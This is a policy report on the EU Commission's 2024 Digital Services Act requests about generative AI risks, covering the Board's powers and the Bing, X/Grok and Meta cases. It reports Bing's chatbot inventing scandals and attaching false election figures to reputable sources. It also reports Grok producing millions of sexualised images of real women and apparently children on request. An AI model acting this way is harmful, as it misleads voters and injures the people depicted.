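# The European Commission's March 2024 requests on generative AI risks and the European Board for Digital Services

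## What is the European Board for Digital Services, and what can the Commission demand of large platforms?

On 14 March 2024 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, sent formal requests for information to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how the eight services were handling the risks of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The next day the European Board for Digital Services (the Board), a group of national regulators that the Commission chairs, held its second meeting.

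The Digital Services Act (the Act) is the legal basis for both the requests and the Board. This EU regulation of October 2022 sets duties for online services, with the strictest duties for the largest. The Act has no chapter on generative AI, so the Commission based its questions to the eight services on the general duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*.

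### The duties of the largest services

The strictest rules apply only to a service that has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as a very large online platform or search engine. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. If a company withholds its user numbers, the Commission may designate the service using other information, after giving the company ten working days to comment.

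The European Commission's *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) lists seven of the eight services among those the Commission designated on 25 April 2023. The eighth is X, against which the Commission had opened its first formal proceedings under the Act in December 2023.

Under Article 34, in the text of the Act from the Council of the European Union, a designated service must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. The article lists four kinds:

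- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

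For all but the first risk, the assessment must cover foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The company must repeat it at least once a year, and also before launching any function "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. For generative AI, the pre-launch requirement may matter more than the yearly one. A company that builds a chatbot into its search engine may have to carry out an assessment before the launch, though the article does not define "critical" and the company is the first to judge whether the function qualifies. It must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to the Commission on request.

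Article 35 then requires the company to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article lists eleven examples, from changing a recommender system to adding age checks, and the company may choose among them or take other measures. The last example covers deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media that show someone saying or doing what they did not. The measures it lists are prominent markings on such images, audio and video, and an easy way for users to flag them. Because this example does not cover text, the list includes no specific measure for hallucinations (false statements that a generative AI system presents as fact) in written answers, and the Commission has to rely on the general duty.

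The duties are so open-ended that an outsider can rarely tell from the service itself whether a company has met them. The evidence is in internal assessments, test results and design decisions. Independent auditors examine compliance once a year at the company's expense, but the Commission needs the documents to check for itself.

### The Board's votes and tasks

Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that enforces the Act in that country and sits on the Board. Under Articles 61 to 63, each member state has one vote and the Board decides by simple majority. The Commission chairs the Board but has no vote. It convenes the meetings, prepares the agenda and provides administrative and analytical support, and the Board needs its consent to adopt rules of procedure.

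The Act describes the Board as an "independent advisory group". The Board advises the coordinators and the Commission, issues opinions, supports joint investigations and helps regulators analyse audit reports. A coordinator that does not follow an opinion addressed to it must give reasons. These articles do not empower the Board to fine a company, open proceedings or send a request like those of 14 March.

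Other articles require the Board to take part. Under Article 35(2), the Board, in cooperation with the Commission, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. Under Article 36, the Commission can order large services to take emergency measures for up to three months if a serious threat to public security or public health arises, but only on the Board's recommendation. The Board has 48 hours to vote. Under Article 75, the Board gives its opinion on a company's plan to end a breach of its risk duties.

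Shortly after the Board's first meeting, Julian Jaursch, a policy director at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, used this list to argue in *More than an advisory group* that the official description understates the Board's role. He pointed out that several procedures cannot be completed without the Board. For instance, the Commission had to consult it before adopting the rules on researchers' access to platform data. If three or more coordinators suspect a breach that harms users in their countries, the Board can ask the coordinator in the company's home state to investigate, and can refer the matter to the Commission if it disagrees with the result. This procedure applies even to the largest services, unless the Commission has already started investigating the same conduct.

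The crisis mechanism is the best evidence for this view. The original draft let the Commission declare a crisis and give orders to the platforms on its own, while the final text requires a vote of national regulators first. In ordinary enforcement, the Board has much less power over the Commission. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion on a company's plan, which means it must weigh the opinion seriously but still makes the decision itself.

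Jaursch was also unsure whether the Board would make full use of its broad, vaguely worded tasks. Without motivated members and enough staff, it could do very little and still comply with the Act. He asked whether the Commission, as chair, would end up leading a "rather passive and reactive group", and warned that it might override the coordinators under the 48-hour deadline. He proposed a modest remedy, a unit in the Board's secretariat to keep up contact with researchers and civil society.

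The Board set up eight working groups in June 2024, according to the European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services*. It held its 21st regular meeting in Brussels on 19 November 2026, according to a press statement (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The Commission must itself consider who leads the Board by February 2027, when Article 91 requires it to report on how the Board has functioned and, if need be, to propose changes to its structure.

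### From a request to a fine

The Commission can take five main steps. It does not have to take them all, and may start with a binding request or go straight to formal proceedings. The percentages in the table are maximums, based on the company's income or worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year.

| Step | Articles | What the company must do | Maximum penalty | The Board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
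| Simple request | 67(2) | Give correct and complete information if it answers | 1% for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | No consultation; the coordinators receive a copy |
| Binding request | 67(3) | Supply the information by the deadline | 1% for a late, incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer; 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay | No consultation; the coordinators receive a copy |
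| Formal proceedings | 66 | Submit to inspections and obey any interim measures | None for the opening itself; 1% for refusing an inspection, 6% for defying interim measures | The Commission notifies it |
| Preliminary findings | 73(2), 79 | Nothing yet; it may reply, and has at least 14 days | None at this stage | It must give its views |
| Decision | 73 to 76 | End the breach and, if it broke the risk duties, submit an action plan | 6% for the breach; 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance | It gives an opinion on the action plan |

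For a company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, 1% is €1 billion and 6% is €6 billion. The daily penalty would be at most about €14 million.

The Commission can fine a company for giving an incomplete answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring the request. It can send a simple request without having opened a case, and must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 74(2)(a), it can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to either a simple request or a formal decision. Under Article 74(2)(b), it can fine a company for failing to reply in time only if it made the request by formal decision, and Article 76 limits daily penalties to the same situation.

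One phrase in Article 74 makes this reading less certain. Point (c) also allows a fine for companies that "fail or refuse to provide complete information", without specifying the type of request. But the same point deals with wrong information from a member of staff, which suggests that it was written for inspections. If it covered every failure to reply, point (b) would be almost redundant.

A simple request puts pressure on a company mainly because a binding one can follow. The request that Microsoft received on 14 March was non-binding, according to dpa's *EU Commission gives Microsoft 10 days to hand over Bing AI documents*, and in May 2024 the Commission followed it with a binding one about Bing. The company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a binding request, but otherwise has to comply. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information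 under the Digital Services Act* (2024) describes such a request as an investigatory act that does not prejudge later steps, such as formal proceedings.

The Board has no say over either type of request. But as Articles 66(4) and 79 are worded, if the Commission wants to fine a company for a bad or missing answer, it must first issue preliminary findings, and the Board must give its views on them.

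The Commission must suspect a breach to open formal proceedings. Once it does so, national regulators lose their powers over the same conduct and must pass on what they know to the Commission. The Commission can inspect premises and demand explanations of algorithms. It can also order interim measures if users face urgent and serious damage. The company can offer commitments, and if the Commission makes them binding, the case can end without a finding of breach. Article 63 lists advice on proceedings among the Board's tasks, but Article 66 requires the Commission only to notify the Board when it opens them.

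The Board formally gives its views after the Commission issues preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and the measures the Commission is considering. The company can consult the file and reply. The Board must submit its views within the same period, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of them. Meta reached this stage on 3 December 2026 over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in proceedings opened in April 2024. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had yet to consult the Board.

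If the Commission confirms its findings, it must adopt a decision of non-compliance and order the company to end the breach. It may also fine the company if the breach was intentional or negligent. A company that has broken its risk duties must also send an action plan, including an independent audit, to the Commission, the coordinators and the Board. The Board has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

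The whole process is slow. In the first case, against X, the Commission took about seven months to move from formal proceedings to preliminary findings in July 2024, and nearly seventeen more to fine the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, according to the dates in *EU Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm SHMA.

### The Board in early 2024

The Board was less than a month old when the Commission sent its questions about generative AI. It first met officially on 19 February 2024, two days after the Act began to apply to online services of all sizes. National regulators had been meeting unofficially since October 2023, according to Kroet's *Digital services oversight board to start meeting*.

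Many member states had nobody to send in an official capacity. In mid-February, two-thirds of them, including France and Germany, had not yet officially established their coordinators. Around ten still had none at the end of March (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024, *Digital Services Act Roundup*). Germany settled on its coordinator on 21 March, six days after the Board's second meeting. Article 62 of the Act lets the Board work without the missing members. But besides voting, a coordinator can ask the Commission to look into a large service that it suspects of a breach, and it supplies information from its own country once an investigation is under way.

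On 24 April 2024 the Commission began infringement procedures against Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. According to the European Commission's *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia* (2024), each had either failed to designate a coordinator or not given its coordinator sufficient powers.

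## What did the Commission ask the eight services in March 2024, and why then?

On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent requests to the six companies that owned the eight services: Microsoft (Bing), Google (Google Search and YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Snap (Snapchat), ByteDance (TikTok) and X Corp. (X).

The Commission wanted two things, according to the parts of its announcement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*, an article from a law firm. It asked what the companies were doing about the risks of generative AI, and gave three examples:

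- hallucinations;
- the viral spread of deepfakes;
- the automated manipulation of services in ways that can mislead voters.

It also asked for information and internal documents on how the companies had assessed and reduced the effects of generative AI in nine areas. These were electoral processes, the spread of illegal content, fundamental rights, gender-based violence, the protection of minors, mental well-being, personal data, consumer protection and intellectual property. The first eight follow the list of systemic risks in Article 34 of the Act. The article does not name intellectual property, though content that infringes copyright can count as illegal content.

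The companies had 22 days, until 5 April, to answer the questions about elections and 43 days, until 26 April, to answer the rest.

The internal documents were probably the more useful part of the request, because a dated risk assessment shows whether a company considered a risk before launching a product. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, noted that the purpose of an inquiry limits how much the Commission can demand.

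On the same day, the Commission asked LinkedIn about advertisements that use sensitive personal data to target people, and opened formal proceedings against the Chinese shopping site AliExpress. The AliExpress case was further along because the Commission had already studied the company's risk report and its answers to earlier requests. With the eight services, it was mostly still collecting information. Associated Press' *Europe asks Google, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms* (2024) reported that a deeper investigation could follow but was not guaranteed. The Commission was already investigating X, and later used X's answers about generative AI in that case.

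### Creating AI content and spreading it

The Commission said its questions covered "both the dissemination and the creation" of generative AI content. The distinction matters because the eight services do different things. A social network mainly carries what its users upload. If someone posts a deepfake of a candidate, the network can label it, recommend it to fewer people or remove it, and other users can report it.

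Few of these remedies work when a search engine's chatbot gives a voter the wrong election date. The company's own system generated the answer, and perhaps only one person will read it, so nobody else can report it. An AI label adds little, because the user already knows the answer comes from AI. The company has to make the answers more accurate, or have the chatbot decline the question and point to an official source.

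According to the European Commission, its request to Bing concerned two features that create content: the chatbot Copilot in Bing, and Image Creator by Designer, which makes pictures from a written prompt. If the Commission had asked only about the spread of content, Microsoft could have described how Bing ranks links and left out the chatbot. The Commission could ask about the chatbot because it was part of Bing, a designated service, and none of the eight services was a stand-alone chatbot.

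### The 2023 study of Bing's chatbot

Three months before the requests, researchers had published evidence that Bing's chatbot gave voters false information. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) tested the chatbot, then called Bing Chat, on the Swiss federal election and the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of October 2023. AlgorithmWatch is a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics is a non-profit that investigates algorithms.

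With help from political scientists and local journalists, the researchers wrote 3,515 questions about how to vote, who was running, what the polls showed and what the parties stood for. Automated browsers then put the questions to the chatbot from German and Swiss internet addresses between late August and early October. Bing often blocked the browsers, so the researchers could use only 867 questions. They repeated these to collect 5,759 answers, and thirteen people checked and classified 1,374 of the answers.

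Of the answers they checked, 420 (31%) contained a factual error, 538 (39%) evaded the question and 416 (30%) were accurate. The study's summary rounds the share of wrong answers up to a third. About half of the non-evasive answers were wrong.

| Language of the question | Answers checked | Accurate | Evasive | With a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
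| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |

Many of the errors concerned simple facts. The chatbot repeatedly named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, more than a year after he had retired from politics. AlgorithmWatch reported in its interim findings that on 12 September the chatbot put the Freie Wähler party at 4% in Bavaria, when forecasts that day gave the party 12 to 17%. The chatbot also invented scandals, and in one answer it falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobbying group to promote the legalisation of cannabis products. It often gave a false figure and cited a reliable news outlet that had reported the correct one, so voters who saw the citation had a reason to trust the error.

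The answers did not improve as the elections approached and more information became available. The same question could produce a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next week.

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics sent Microsoft some of the questions in early October. Microsoft replied that it had made "significant improvements" to accuracy, that the chatbot now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the examples. It also advised people to use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although the default remained "Balanced".

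About a month later the researchers repeated the questions they had shared with Microsoft and added 14 that it had not seen. The chatbot now reported polls more accurately and no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels. It still gave wrong lists of Swiss candidates, and it invented a story in two of three tests about corruption allegations. The researchers concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. The second test was small, and its results fit a simpler explanation, that Microsoft had fixed particular answers but not the general fault.

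The 31% error rate comes from questions the researchers chose, so it is not the rate an ordinary voter would have met. Some questions were leading, such as a request to explain why a named politician faced corruption allegations. But the chatbot also failed on simple questions. When asked 13 times who the parties' top candidates were in Hesse, it answered correctly three times. The study does not show how many voters used the chatbot or changed their minds because of it.

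Microsoft's first transparency report for Bing under the Act, from November 2023, mentioned Bing Chat once, according to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics. It did not explain how the company was reducing the risk to elections. This lack of detail helps explain why the Commission wanted internal documents.

### Why the Commission asked in March

The first deadline, 5 April, fell two months before the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024. According to Associated Press, Commission officials said they wanted to know whether the platforms were ready for a "high-impact" deepfake that appears at the last minute and spreads widely. Such a fake is hard to counter because journalists and the candidate have little time to expose it before people vote.

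EU lawmakers had just approved the AI Act, the bloc's new law on artificial intelligence, but its provisions on generative AI would not apply until 2025. The Digital Services Act had applied to the first large services since August 2023, so the Commission could use it immediately.

The Commission was also writing guidelines on elections for the largest services, its first under Article 35. It published a draft on 8 February and took comments until 7 March, a week before it sent the requests. The draft already identified generative AI as a risk, as The Decoder noted in its report on the requests.

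| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 February | The Commission publishes the draft election guidelines |
| 7 March | The consultation on the draft closes |
| 14 March | The Commission sends the requests to the eight services |
| 15 March | The Board holds its second meeting |
| 26 March | The Commission approves and publishes the text of the guidelines |
| 5 April | Answers on elections are due |
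| 24 April | The Commission reports on an election stress test |
| 25 April | The Board holds its third meeting |
| 26 April | The remaining answers are due; the Commission formally adopts the guidelines |
| 6 to 9 June | European Parliament elections |

On 26 March, the date many accounts give for the guidelines, the Commission approved "the content of a draft Communication" (European Commission, *Approval of the content of a draft Communication from the Commission*, 2024). It formally adopted the guidelines a month later, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*. The companies therefore had to answer the election questions before the guidelines were formally in force, though they could read the approved text for the last ten days before the deadline.

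### What the guidelines recommend on generative AI

*Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (European Commission, 2024) recommends ways to meet the existing duty in Article 35 to reduce systemic risks, without adding legal duties. Like the requests, the guidelines distinguish services that can create misleading AI content from services that can spread it.

For services that create it, the Commission recommends that companies:

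- make AI content detectable, for instance with watermarks or metadata, above all when it concerns candidates or parties;
- base election information on reliable sources as far as possible, and cite those sources accurately;
- warn users about possible errors and direct them to authoritative sources;
- have internal teams and outside experts try to make the system fail on election topics before its release, and then release it in stages;
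- measure the accuracy of answers about elections and keep monitoring it;
- block prompts that break the company's rules on elections;
- show, where possible, the sources behind a written answer.

These recommendations partly fill the gap that Article 35 leaves on hallucinations. Several address faults that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found in Bing Chat, such as false figures attributed to reliable outlets. But the Commission set no maximum error rate, so a company could measure accuracy, find that a fifth of its answers were wrong and still argue that it had followed the guidelines, provided it took what it considered "appropriate actions".

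For services that spread AI content, the Commission uses weaker wording and asks companies to "consider" its suggestions. It suggests that they adapt and enforce their terms so that AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process reach fewer people. It also suggests that they label deepfakes clearly, keep the label on when users share the content, give advertisers a way to mark AI-generated advertisements, and look for the watermarks that the makers of AI tools have added. Looking for watermarks fails if a deepfake's maker uses a tool that adds none, which is likely when the aim is to deceive.

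The guidelines also cover deepfakes released late in a campaign, which had worried officials. The Commission recommends that each company prepare a procedure for incidents during an election, involve its senior leadership and test the procedure in advance. It suggests keeping offices in different parts of the world on duty so that someone can respond at any hour.

The Commission asks for the measures on generative AI only where they are technically feasible, and tells companies to protect political expression, parody and satire. Before banning a type of deceptive but legal AI content, a company must assess how the ban would affect fundamental rights.

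### Whether the guidelines came too late

The guidelines came late for the June elections by their own timetable. The Commission recommends that companies have their measures working "at least one to six months before an electoral period". Six months before the vote was early December 2023, two months before the draft appeared. Companies had about ten weeks between the publication of the approved text and the first day of voting, and less than six weeks after its formal adoption. That is enough time to write a warning or change a labelling policy, but watermarking takes longer because other companies' systems must be able to read the marks.

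The delay was less serious than it looks from these dates, because the companies' legal duty did not depend on the guidelines. They had been required to give the Commission a risk assessment, including one for elections, since their duties under the Act began. The Commission had also discussed election preparations with several of them after August 2023, and they could see from the February draft what it was likely to recommend. The guidelines also apply to later national and European elections.

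In one respect, the requests suited the short time available better than guidelines did, because they set a deadline and asked for documents, while guidelines let a company decide when and how to act. A company that had not assessed its chatbot's effect on elections would have had to admit it by 5 April, stay silent and risk a binding request, or give a misleading answer and risk a fine.

### The Board and the stress test

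The Board met on 15 March, when the companies already had the requests, so that meeting cannot have shaped them.

The Board had a clearer part in the guidelines. According to the guidelines, the Commission "cooperated with the Digital Services Coordinators" through Board meetings when finalising them. The Commission lists only one Board meeting, on 15 March, between the end of the consultation on 7 March and the approval of the text on 26 March, so that is most likely when the coordinators commented on the near-final text. The Commission does not say in the guidelines what the coordinators proposed or whether it changed anything as a result. It also drew on round tables with companies and civil society groups, and on 77 replies to the public consultation (Lacourt, 2024, *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*).

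Under the guidelines, a company that does not know which national authority deals with election risks can go to the national coordinator, if the country has appointed one.

In April the Commission rehearsed an election crisis with the platforms, the coordinators and civil society organisations. They worked through fictitious scenarios based on past attempts at interference, according to the Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024), published on 24 April. Some involved deepfakes and other AI-altered audio and video. Others involved networks of fake accounts, threats meant to silence people, false information about how to vote, incitement to violence, and cyberattacks that support a disinformation campaign.

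Unlike written answers, an exercise of this kind can test whether a company's staff and the national regulators reach each other quickly when a fake is already spreading. The scenarios, as the Commission described them, involved people trying to manipulate voters. None described a search engine's chatbot misinforming voters without anyone intending it, the problem AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had documented.

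The participants compared the platforms' preparations with the guidelines and found gaps in those preparations and in cooperation between the groups. In its account, the Commission does not identify the gaps or the companies concerned. The Board held its third meeting the next day, 25 April, six weeks before voting began.

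## What happened to the eight services after March 2024?

### The binding request to Bing

On 17 May 2024, three weeks after the last deadline in the March requests, the Commission sent Microsoft a binding request about the same two Bing features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. Microsoft had until 27 May to supply internal documents and data, ten days before voting began in the European Parliament elections.

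Microsoft replied to the March request but left things out, so the European Commission asked for documents and data "not disclosed in Bing's previous response". Some news reports wrongly said that Microsoft had not replied. The Commission later updated its announcement to make clear that the new request was a second round of questions, according to Kroet's *Microsoft urged to answer EU questions on Generative AI*.

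The Commission also said for the first time that it suspected a breach. It thought Bing might have broken the Act over the three risks, including hallucinations, that the Commission had named as examples in March. It could have opened formal proceedings on that suspicion, but asked for documents first.

Microsoft reported revenue of about $212 billion for the financial year ending 30 June 2023. In May 2024 the maximum fine for a late or incomplete answer, 1% of annual turnover, was therefore about $2.1 billion, plus up to about $29 million for each day of delay. Revenue was about $245 billion in the next financial year, so the maximum for a fine imposed in the twelve months after 30 June 2024 would have been about $2.5 billion. These sums assume that the turnover of the whole Microsoft group counts. The Commission lists an Irish subsidiary as the provider of Bing, and the maximum would be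 lower if only that company's turnover counted.

Microsoft said it was "deeply committed" to safe online experiences and had been "fully cooperating" with the request, which it called voluntary. It also pointed to the tools it had introduced for the 2024 elections.

The organisations that had tested Bing's chatbot in 2023 welcomed the Commission's move, but one of their researchers, Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, doubted that Microsoft could fix the chatbot's errors. In heise's *Hallucinations*, he attributed them to the "probabilistic nature of large language models" and argued that a chatbot that cannot be accurate should decline difficult questions. If he is right, internal documents about accuracy tests would matter less than documents about which questions Microsoft had decided to block.

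The outcome for Bing is largely unknown. The European Commission's public list of enforcement actions, as of 6 November 2026, contains no formal proceedings or fine against Bing. The only later entry for Bing is another request for information, dated 23 September 2025, with no subject given. The list does not record whether Microsoft met the May deadline or what its documents contained.

### The request to X in May 2024

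Nine days before it wrote to Microsoft, the Commission sent X a request that was mainly about content moderation staff but also returned to generative AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024), X had cut its team of content moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced the number of EU languages the team covered from 11 to 7. The Commission also wanted more detail on how X had assessed and reduced the effects of generative AI tools on elections, illegal content and fundamental rights. X had until 17 May to answer on both subjects.

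The Commission said this simple request built on X's earlier replies, including those about reducing the risks of generative AI. The Commission was therefore using those replies in its existing proceedings against X.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in those proceedings for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and insufficient access to data for researchers, according to RTÉ's *EU launches investigation into X's AI tool Grok* (2026). Generative AI was not among the grounds. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's measures to correct the breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. Those measures did not settle the separate case about Grok.

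### What users made Grok do

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought X in March 2025. People can use it on its own website and app. On X, they can talk to it privately or tag its account in a post to get a public reply.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results on X. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

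The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January and classified them with the help of AI. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Center then applied the shares in the sample to all the images from those eleven days, about 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

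| | In the sample of 20,000 | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images that probably show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The sample is large enough to make the 65% share precise. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen it. The estimate of three million sexualised images counts adults in bikinis, so it includes many images that may have been legal, though a woman whose photograph Grok altered without her consent was still harmed.

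Two other analyses found the same pattern. Conger and other New York Times reporters used AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked at more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

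X first warned users that making illegal images with Grok would carry the same consequences as uploading illegal content. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, and about a week later it said the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. As of 22 January, Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

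### The Commission's investigation of Grok

The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives two grounds:

- X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
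- X may not have carried out a separate risk assessment of Grok's functions, and sent it to the Commission, before launching them.

The second ground, the pre-launch duty in Article 34, matters because X's yearly assessments could not have addressed the image-editing surge in time, since the third covered the year to 30 June 2025. But Grok had been part of X since 2024, so the yearly assessments could have included the chatbot itself.

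At the same time, the Commission extended its 2023 proceedings to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommender systems, which select the posts users see. The extension includes X's planned switch to a recommender system based on Grok.

Officials told RTÉ that they had been watching Grok since a surge of antisemitic material associated with it in autumn 2025. The Commission had then asked X what risk assessments it was making of Grok. The officials did not trace the case to the requests of March 2024. They said the scale of the problem mattered because the Commission has to show that the risk is systemic, while national authorities can pursue individual illegal images.

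One official said that X would probably have made none of its January changes without pressure from the Commission. X had faced a public outcry and investigations in several countries by then, so the claim is hard to test. The officials described X's compliance staff as cooperative but thought the changes had not removed the systemic risk.

The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, is taking part in the investigation because X has its European headquarters in Ireland. Maria Walsh, an Irish member of the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to suspend Grok in the EU during the investigation.

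As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list included no preliminary findings on Grok. Suzanne Vergnolle, a French legal scholar, still described the investigation as open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. In its first case against X, the Commission reached preliminary findings in about seven months.

### Whether X had to assess Grok

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) summarises a forthcoming study of X's risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly reports X has published mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in January that Grok was "nowhere" in the reports.

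Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out of its risk assessment. Article 34 covers a designated service and "its related systems", and Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok must be either part of the service or a related system. If a company could decide which built-in products to count, it could leave out the riskiest ones.

The Act does not define a related system, which is a weak point. Yaşar (2026) argues in *Digital Services Act as AI governance* that Grok probably qualifies. Article 34 expressly includes algorithmic systems, and under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), companies should consider any system that may contribute to the risks. A recital in the EU's AI Act also places AI models built into a designated platform under that platform's risk duties. Users open Grok from a tab on X and can post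 its pictures directly. After the merger, Musk said that the futures of xAI and X were "intertwined".

But Yaşar also sees reasons for doubt. Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act mainly for content that users upload, and content that a platform generates itself fits awkwardly into it. The AI Act has its own systemic risk rules for the most powerful models, based on a different idea of systemic risk, and it is unclear how the two sets of rules will work together.

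Even if X wins this argument, it must still limit the spread of illegal images on its platform, whatever tool made them. The dispute affects whether X also has duties when the images are created. If Grok is a related system, X may have to put safeguards into the chatbot and the model behind it, but if Grok is a separate service, X could argue that its duties begin only when someone posts an image.

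X has not publicly set out a detailed legal defence. Commission officials said only that the company appeared to regard Grok as a separate entity. When the investigation opened, X pointed to its statement of 14 January, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (2026). In its statements that month, X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

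In its third risk report, X (2025) limits the assessment to its "designated service". It acknowledges that new generative AI models make illegal AI content more likely, and says that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". This wording implies that AI images come to X from elsewhere. X also says that it enforces its rules on all content, however it was made, and that it assesses functions likely to have a critical impact before launching them. The Commission now has to establish whether X carried out such an assessment for Grok.

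Vergnolle also criticises how the reports handle child safety. X's approach to protecting minors was mostly to check ages and control minors' access to the platform. It called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated the risk of its spread as low. That rating is harder to defend after January 2026, although X made it before the surge. Vergnolle overstates one piece of evidence by writing that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and it counts sexualised images of people who appear to be children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

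The complaint about missing information also applies to services other than X. From January 2024 to June 2026, Vergnolle directed the Chaire sur la modération des contenus, a research chair on content moderation at Cnam, a French higher education institution. The chair's final report, *Œuvrer pour une modération au service du débat public* (2026), describes the large services' risk reports as opaque, self-promoting and hard to compare. The chair recommended that these reports follow a common structure, include more source data and fully explain their methods.

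A new EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has not yet enforced the existing ones against Grok.

### Meta and AI-made impersonations

On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had received billions of views in the EU.

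In its findings, the Commission says it believes Meta did not properly assess scammers' recurring tactics, such as using AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. The scam advertisements falsely suggest that these people have made money from an investment. Users who click usually reach a fraudulent page, which may ask for payment details.

The Commission's other objections would also apply to scams made without AI. It says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly risk reports.

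The remedies the Commission suggests are also general. Its examples include verifying who is behind an advertisement, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks, but not labelling AI content. Checking an advertiser's identity could work regardless of how the scammer made the picture.

The Commission will now consult the Board on the findings. The Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, who are members of the Board, have already passed on complaints in the case as national regulators. The Commission also used Meta's replies to requests for information, but did not say whether these included its 2024 answers about generative AI.

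### The record of all eight services

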